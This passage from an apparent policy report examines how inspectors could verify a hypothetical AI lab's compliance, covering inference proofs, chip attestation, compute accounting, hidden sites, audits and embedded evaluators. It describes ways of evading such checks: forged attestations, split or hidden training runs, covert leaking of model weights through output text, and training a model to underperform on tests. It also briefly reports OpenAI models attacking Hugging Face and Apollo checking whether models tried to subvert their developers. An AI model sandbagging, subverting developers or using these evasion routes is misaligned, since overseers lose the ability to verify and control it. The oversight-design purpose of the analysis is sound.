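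A valid proof also doesn't show that a large model did the work. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company chooses weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the company did run the model it committed to.

### Faster proofs with weaker guarantees

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a small random part of the computation. The company commits to every intermediate value the model calculated while producing an answer. The checker picks one value at the output and recalculates it from the values that fed into it. The checker then picks one of those values and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

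For Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same machine. The lightweight proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the weights. The lightweight proof is designed to detect a company that runs a substantially different model from the one it committed to. The researchers tried to forge intermediate values that would pass the check and failed, but they have not proved that a cleverer forgery is impossible.

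### What Lab A could and could not show

With these methods, Lab A could commit to a model and show that the evaluator's test ran on it and produced particular answers, but someone would still have to grade those answers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which two opposing parties help a referee decide which of two models is more accurate. When the parties disagree about facts that take a lot of work to establish, the referee checks one disputed fact and then relies on the party that was right. If Lab A and the evaluator disagreed about 40 answers, the referee might need only one laboratory experiment. But this works only if one party is honest and makes no mistakes. If both had made some honest mistakes, the referee would learn little about the other 39 answers by checking one.

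Lab A could still test one model and release another. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose attaching signed claims about a model's training and tests to the hash of its file, and refusing to deploy a file that doesn't match. They have not yet tested the system, and Lab A could bypass this check on its own servers. A stronger check would sample answers that customers received and require proof that the tested model produced them. If 1% of the answers came from another model, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them 99.3% of the time. This would require customers to share some of their conversations, and it would miss a secret release to customers who were not in the sample.

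Repeating the test would not show whether the score reflected the model's full ability. If Lab A had trained the model to do badly on biology questions, it would do just as badly the second time, and a proof would confirm the low score. The evaluator could fine-tune the model on similar tasks to bring out any hidden ability. At the speeds in the table, it would take 17 to 35 hours to prove that 500 steps of this fine-tuning started from the committed model, for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A high score after fine-tuning would be strong evidence of a hidden ability, but another low score would not prove that the model had none.

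None of these methods can rule out a model that Lab A never committed to. Finding one would require an account of what all of the lab's chips were doing, including any it had not declared.

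## Can chips and data centres reveal what a lab leaves out?

Lab A could document every step of one training run and leave a second run out of its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits verification into two tasks. An inspector has to show that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and also that the developer left nothing out. Omitted work could be on chips the inspector knows about or at an undeclared site.

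Omissions are harder to detect than false declarations. An inspector can test a declaration, perhaps by replaying part of the run it describes, but an omission leaves nothing to replay. Yet verifying any promise not to do something depends on finding omissions. For example, "We trained no model above 10^26 operations" is true only if every chip that could have done the work was doing something else.

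### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting". The inspector works out how much computing a lab's chips could have done, then checks whether the declared work uses all of it.

Suppose Lab A owns 60,000 chips, which provide 172.8 million chip-hours in 120 days. It declares 57.6 million for training the new model, 85 million for answering customers, 14 million for experiments and 4.2 million as idle. That leaves 12 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation, 12 million chip-hours yield 1.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to bring the declared training total of 8.3 × 10^25 just past the threshold. The inspector would therefore have to account for Lab A's chip time to within about 7%.

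Power meters and other sensors could help reveal an undeclared run, which might make the declared jobs look unnecessarily slow or make the chips draw more power than those jobs need. But Baker and colleagues expect such measurements to be imprecise, and think they suit cases where a small undeclared share of the computing does not matter. This model is so close to the threshold that even a small undeclared share matters.

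### Chips that sign for their own work

Better evidence might come from the chips themselves. An attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it ran. On a recent AI chip such as NVIDIA's H100, the process works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, where the owner is not supposed to be able to read it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries an approved signature.
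3. The chip runs a program in a protected mode, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the work.
4. The chip signs a report that identifies the software, and an outsider checks the signature.

Baker and colleagues would extend these reports to every job, so that a certificate could link a finished model to particular code and data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have already used the protected mode in a pilot safety test. According to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), neither side had to show the other its private data. An evaluator could use the protected mode to hide the biological-misuse test questions from Lab A, which would make it harder for the lab to train a model to fail them.

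The weakness is physical security. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading chip companies, according to Baker and colleagues. Researchers with physical access have also forged attestations. Chip makers designed these features mainly for cloud computing, to protect customers from one another and from the operator's software. They generally did not try to stop a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine.

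Lab A owns the machines and the building, and with $500 million at stake, it could spend months tampering with the machines in private. A valid signature would show that someone had used a genuine key, but not that the chip had done what the report described.

Tampering with chips one at a time would be slow, which gives some protection. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a government to tamper with thousands of chips individually. Lab A would need false reports from about 4,200 chips to hide 12 million chip-hours in 120 days. A software flaw common to all of them would make falsifying the reports much easier. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

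Ansari also reports that the protected mode does not yet cover jobs spread over many chips. The source for this is from April 2025, so newer chips may no longer have this limit.

### A second processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a design meant to avoid relying on the AI chip to report on itself. It puts the chip in a sealed case with a separate "guarantee processor" that handles all data going in and out. Opening the case would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source, so that Lab A and its inspectors could both look for hidden functions.

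To count operations, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next processor adds its own share. If three groups of chips contributed 3.1, 2.9 and 2.3 × 10^25 operations, the last receipt could show only that the total was below 10^26, keeping the exact figure private. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a signed certificate like this that the owner could choose to show. Lab A's contract could check the signature automatically.

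Receipts could also support a claim that something did not happen. If the receipts for a data centre, including those for idle time, add up to its full capacity, its chips had no time for another run.

FlexHEG could replace part of the bond. An owner could lock the chips into a rule that can't be cancelled for a fixed period. The chips might then act as a hardware version of the Airlock, keeping any model trained with more than 10^26 operations encrypted until the evaluator had signed a passing report.

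Nobody has a working prototype, though, and Petrie and colleagues think high physical security could take several years. The receipts would miss an undeclared model that had written some of the training data, as would a repeat of the training. Lab A could also build one system from two models of 6 × 10^25 operations each, and the chips would have no simple way to detect that the two belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect a system divided like this to perform worse than a single large model, so a lower threshold might compensate.

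### Recording everything that enters or leaves

A different design leaves the chips alone and monitors the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for all the traffic between a group of AI chips and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites details in which Lab A could hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers and the exact timing of each packet. Lab A and the inspector generate the random replacements jointly, so neither controls them.
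2. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. Lab A stores the contents.
3. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. Lab A has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and compare the results.

Splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of the signals, so each can check the other's equipment. The two sides therefore don't need to find a processor they both trust, which would be very hard.

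Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a lab that had misreported 0.1% of its records. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the disks needed to store a year of traffic in the least compact format would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. These are estimates backed by a small software simulation, and nobody has built the gateway.

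The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers, because small variations in the text can carry a hidden message. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

The gateway could help expose a secret release. If Lab A served an untested model to ten customers from a monitored cluster, the gateway would hash their conversations too. But if those conversations made up one record in 100,000, the inspector would have only a 3% chance of finding one with 3,200 checks, and would need about 300,000 checks for a 95% chance. The gateway also makes it hard to take the results of an undeclared run out of the cluster, provided that no other cable or radio link leaves the building, but it can't prevent the run itself.

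### Sites that nobody declared

None of this equipment helps at a site the inspector doesn't know about. At 40% utilisation, about 7,900 of Lab A's chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year. About 1,400 could perform the missing 1.7 × 10^25 operations in the same time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before inspectors can no longer find it. It measures size in H100s, which are about as fast as Lab A's invented chips.

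| Chips at the site | Power | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers unusually large for the building, which satellites can photograph |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Little, since hotels and supermarkets have similar cooling equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Both of Lab A's hypothetical sites would be under 10 megawatts. Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses draw steady power all day too. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected if its owner disguised it. They base the 10,000 figure on a single open study,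 and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A lab might also try to hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect one. Baker and colleagues point out that the lab would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, whose staff could report the project.

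Tracking chips may work better than searching for buildings. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. A registry could give each new chip an identity at the factory and record every sale, which is practical because few factories make advanced chips. Existing chips would be harder to register. The time a chip takes to respond to a trusted server can also show roughly where it is, but usually only which country it is in.

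Inspectors can check a registry by sampling. If Lab A had moved 8,000 of its 60,000 registered chips elsewhere, an inspector who asked to see 30 at random would have almost a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Sampling would not detect chips that Lab A had bought through another company and never registered, because they would not be on the list.

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss agreements between countries. A company would probably find it harder to hide a data centre than a country would, because the company does not control its electricity supplier, its landlord or the police. Lab A might find it easier to rent computing power than to hide a site of its own.

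### Work split among sites or rented from others

At $2 per chip-hour, Lab A could rent the missing 12 million chip-hours for $24 million, far less than the $300 million it would gain from a breach. It could split the work among several cloud companies so that none of them noticed a large run. Ansari cites an analysis in which a developer hides a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

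Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Software can also identify AI training from patterns in power and network use with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Each company has records only of its own customers, but Lab A could authorise every cloud company to give the inspector any records of the lab's use. A friendly start-up could still rent the chips in its own name, so the cloud companies would have to establish who was really paying.

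Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest models.

Lab A's agreement can avoid much of this search by putting the burden of proof on the lab. It already treats a model released without signed training records as above the threshold. With FlexHEG, it could require an unbroken chain of receipts from the random starting weights to the released file, wherever the work took place. Any stage run on rented chips without guarantee processors would leave a gap, and Lab A would then need the evaluator's report before release, even if the inspector never found those chips.

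This works because the promise concerns a released model, which someone can compare with its receipts. It would not expose a secret release. If Lab A had promised never to train a model above 10^26 operations, the inspector would again have to search for every chip.

### Six layers and the weakest link

Every method has gaps, so Baker and colleagues combine them into six largely independent layers. In principle, each layer would cover the whole problem by itself, from false declarations to hidden sites.

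| Layer | What it relies on | Difficulty in Lab A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed reports of each chip's work | Lab A has physical control of the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | The margin of error may exceed 7% |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who choose to report | A small, loyal group may do the work |
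| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | A private agreement cannot order an intelligence operation |

Adding layers of checks helps only where they cover the same gap. Suppose the checks caught 90% of false declarations and 90% of undeclared runs in known data centres, but only 10% of runs at hidden sites. Lab A would use a hidden site, so its chance of getting caught would be about 10%. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the deterrence condition would require a bond of $3.75 billion. Better attestation in the known data centres would not reduce the required bond. Three independent methods that each found half of all hidden sites would raise the chance of detection there to 87.5%.

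The human layers also make the technical ones harder to defeat, because tampering with thousands of chips or equipping a secret site takes accomplices, who could report it. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

### What works now

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. Some of the main ones are:

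| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspections |
| Near-term | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips by response time |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters, attestation that withstands a determined owner, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

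The methods that would help most with a strict treaty are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in 2026, enough chips would have them between about 2031 and 2034. Lab A's agreement ends in 2028, so it would have to depend mainly on billing records, inspections and whatever registry existed by then.

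Harack thinks that the protected mode in current chips is "probably enough to get us started", that regulators could use the pilot's approach at scale today, and that a fuller system would take "a few years". He would not rely on current chips against a determined effort by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that labs or governments could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

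Much of the difference comes from assumptions about who might cheat. Harack considers companies that want to show customers and regulators that they follow the rules. Lab A is also a company, but it has $500 million at stake and keeps the machines in its own building, so it is closer to the harder case.

Some critics doubt that better hardware will ever be enough. Ansari cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This argument seems too strong for today's largest training runs, which still need thousands of specialised chips, but it will become more persuasive if developers learn to train leading models across many small sites.

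### What a contract could use

If the hardware matured, Lab A's contract could read several hardware outputs directly. It could compare a signed operation count with 10^26, and the tested model's hash with the released model's.

The contract should tolerate small gaps in a chip's receipts and require an inspector to investigate larger gaps or a broken seal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's experience training Llama 3, that AI chips suffer one unexpected failure about every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, Lab A's declared run would have about 1,150 failures, or nearly ten a day. If a failure could interrupt a chip's receipts and any gap cost Lab A its bond, it might lose $500 million on the first day even if it were honest.

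No device can answer some questions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips used to search a computer system for weaknesses, where the computation is the same whether the owner means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Similarly, Lab A's hardware could certify that version 2 of the biological-misuse test ran on a particular file and gave a score of 24 out of 100, but an expert in biology would still have to judge whether the test was well designed and whether a model that scores 24 is safe to release.

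## How reliable are conventional audits as a source of the facts?

Auditors judge things like whether a test was well designed. They can read Lab A's confidential records, interview the people who wrote them, and follow up on anything that looks wrong. Suppose an engineer mentions "the August run", but the training records show no run in August. The auditor can ask what the engineer meant, request that month's electricity bill, and talk to whoever scheduled the chips. A token holder would never hear the remark, and a sensor measures only what it was designed to measure.

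A recent case shows how much confidential access can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

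If a bond had depended on whether the figure had reached two, voters reading the public report would have had little reason to doubt the answer "no", but METR could see that it was close. Even with this access, METR could not always give the firm yes or no that an automated agreement needs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

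### Four assurance levels

Some audits are much more thorough than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that show how much an auditor checked independently and how much they took on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
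| 2 (moderate) | Months; samples of logs, records of computing, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Years; every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
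| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident hardware records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment. They called level 3 at least "very difficult" and level 4 "infeasible", but suggested that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The date for level 4 looks optimistic because it depends partly on chips that sign reliable records of their own work, and by Ansari's figures not enough chips will have such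 features until the 2030s.

For Lab A, the difference between levels 2 and 3 is the important one. A level 2 auditor could repeat part of the biological-misuse test and check that the released model was the one the evaluator had tested, which would catch a careless breach. But this auditor assumes that the lab isn't actively deceiving anyone, and a lab that understates its training run to save $500 million is. Suppose a level 2 audit caught 80% of careless breaches but only 30% of deliberate ones. A lab deciding whether to cheat would consider the 30% chance of being caught, so the bond would have to be $1 billion even with no false alarms.

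An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lab may have a well-controlled public product and much riskier models in internal use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, applies this point to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

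### The company that pays the auditor

In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose Lab A pays $1 million a year for audits. An auditor who reports a breach costs Lab A $500 million and will probably lose the contract, so the auditor has a reason to give Lab A the benefit of the doubt. This incentive can bias the auditor's judgment without a bribe, and the auditor may not notice. Lab A could also ask several firms how they would approach the work and hire the most lenient.

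The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. In the control group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the system:

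- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure they called a back-check.
- In the second year, they also based part of the auditors' pay on accuracy.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot. The back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests they chose numbers that would pass.

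Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

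If auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit when 59% were, they caught at most 12% of the violators. At that rate, the deterrence condition would require Lab A's bond to be at least $2.5 billion, even with no false alarms. If the reforms cut missed violations by 80%, auditors would catch about 82%, and a $366 million bond would be enough. The comparison is rough because the 80% covers several pollutants and the 12% only one. Still, changing who hires the auditor could deter a breach more than adding $2 billion to the bond.

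### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI labs

A central pool would be the easiest of these reforms to copy. Labs could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could use the money to hire auditors. But if five labs supplied all of it, they could jointly threaten to cut the funding.

Random assignment works best with many auditors. If only four organisations were qualified to audit Lab A, the lab could try to win over all four with research grants, free computing or the prospect of jobs, though a random draw would still stop it from picking the most lenient. AI auditors would also have few potential clients. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one plant could work for hundreds of others, whereas an AI auditor who upset one lab might lose a fifth of the market.

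Back-checks suit some parts of Lab A's promise better than others. A second team could rerun the biological-misuse test or recount the operations in a sample of training steps, just as engineers can return to the same chimney a few weeks later. But it couldn't settle whether a safeguard is adequate, because two honest experts may disagree about that. A second team would also expose Lab A's secrets to more outsiders. Cost is a smaller obstacle. If each audit cost $1 million, repeating one in five would add an average of $200,000 per audit.

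The experiment tested the reforms mainly as a package, so an agreement that copied only the central pool might benefit much less. In Gujarat, the regulator could also shut down a plant that broke the rules, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest reports. Lab A's bond would have to provide that incentive.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditors have had the payment problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt in separate partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees, stopped auditing public companies within a year.

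Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from angering one client. But the partners who ran the audit worked in Houston, where Enron was the most important client. Lab A's auditor could have the same problem, because a large firm's reputation protects an audit only if the people doing the work care more about the firm than about the account.

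After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It limited the lead audit partner to five consecutive years and made a committee of the company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, although the company still pays for the audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

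In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest US firms was 20%, down from 26%. The average audit is probably better than this, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Financial auditors have licences, detailed standards and more than twenty years of these inspections behind them. AI auditors are only beginning to develop equivalents, so they are unlikely to do better.

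Auditors can also fail by accepting a client's own documents. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in bank accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly gone several years without asking a key bank directly for confirmation. Lab A's auditor should ask for chip invoices and cloud bills directly from the companies that issued them.

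### AI audits in late 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to AI models as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. They usually assessed a model only once and looked much less at how the company managed risk. By late 2026, evaluators had much deeper access at two of the leading labs.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the METR arrangement in more detail. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations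 from AI companies and their staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

This removes the fee, but the lab still chooses the auditor. If Anthropic stopped giving METR access, METR could no longer do the work, though it would lose no income from Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was so uncertain that METR would not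 have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In late November a committee of the UK Parliament wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not provide the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anyone relying on the report therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but it makes METR's independence very important.

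OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted this during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

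OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Under these terms, an auditor who heard about Lab A's August run could follow the lead but couldn't report it until documents or other evidence supported it. This would protect the lab from rumours but also give it a good reason to keep sensitive matters out of writing.

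Mowshowitz thinks that the four organisations are good choices but that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adds that it recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitoring and the two have provisionally agreed on another. These projects are real progress, but each answers specific questions over a few weeks or months. Lab A's agreement needs an auditor to confirm how many operations went into training a model and that the lab left out no training runs. Investigating how fast research is progressing, or whether a monitoring system works, does not establish either.

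### Evaluators inside every lab

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading lab, not only Anthropic, give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), makes these evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two limits on the pace of development. Complying with such a law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

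Two critics had already criticized the September version. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and backs the requirement with the threat of severe fines. Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and evaluators working alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. Karpf adds that if the labs' backers instead paid the evaluators similar salaries, the relationship would resemble Andersen's with Enron.

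Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more specific case against METR, which has few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

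The November proposal would address part of this criticism. If the law required embedded evaluators, a lab could no longer remove all of them when their findings became inconvenient, though it might still choose which organisation to invite. The law would need other rules for salaries and friendships. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between labs and auditors. These would reduce the conflict of interest but make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts.

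Bringing in large firms would ease the staff shortage. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has far more staff than METR and a reputation to protect. But it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, including Anthropic's models. US law restricted a similar mix of auditing and consulting after Enron. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

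### What the law requires

California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of AI evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced labs and whether to define an adequate audit. Even without an audit requirement, the standards and the registry could help the parties to Lab A's agreement choose an auditor.

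Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on published safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. It does not require an annual outside audit. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies some power to verify them. They think the state needs more capable evaluators for this to work.

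The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Lab A's threshold, poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model and reduce its risks. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which normally calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, for instance if a company can't find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand information, appoint independent experts to examine a model, and impose fines, whereas a private auditor whom Lab A refused to admit could only report the refusal.

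The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel companies to hand over evidence. It enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so a false public statement about safety could break the law even if no AI statute applied. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who argues that the agency could do much more to enforce existing rules against AI companies and hold them accountable for harm their products cause.

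If Lab A gave its auditor false records and then advertised the clean result, the FTC could question the executives under oath. But the FTC could take years to reach a conclusion, and Lab A's agreement needs an answer by 30 June 2028.

### Audits and votes compared

For Lab A, an audit and a token-holder vote would differ in almost every respect. The figures for votes come from UMA.

| | Audit | Token-holder vote |
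|---|---|---|
| Access | Confidential records, systems and staff, as far as the lab permits | Public evidence and whatever the two sides publish |
| Cost | $300,000 to several million dollars | Little for an ordinary question, but far more if each voter had to investigate |
| Speed | Weeks to years | Four to six days for a disputed claim |
| Independence | The lab usually chooses the auditor from a small field | Anyone can buy votes; at least one voter had a stake in the answer in about a fifth of disputes |
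| Liability for error | A known firm that the parties can sue | 0.1% of a voter's stake, and only for disagreeing with the majority or not voting |
| Openness to bribery | One team to approach, and future work as a legal inducement | Many voters, but staked tokens worth about $2.6 million could decide the result |

The most important difference between an audit and a vote is access, because voters would mainly be reading documents that an auditor had already signed. A vote is faster and cheaper, but cost should not decide the matter, since even a $5 million audit would cost 1% of the $500 million bond. The audit's slowness is easier to manage if the auditor starts work before the release instead of waiting for a dispute.

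Lab A could bribe either an auditor or the token holders. Suppose it offered its auditor $20 million, disguised as a contract for later work. If a second team repeated one audit in five and detected 80% of false reports, the auditor would have a 16% chance of exposure. The penalty would have to exceed $125 million for the auditor to expect to lose money by taking the bribe. A small nonprofit auditor could not pay that much, but its employees could lose their careers or go to prison. An anonymous token holder who took a bribe would risk much less, and Lab A could also buy the tokens itself without persuading anyone to lie.

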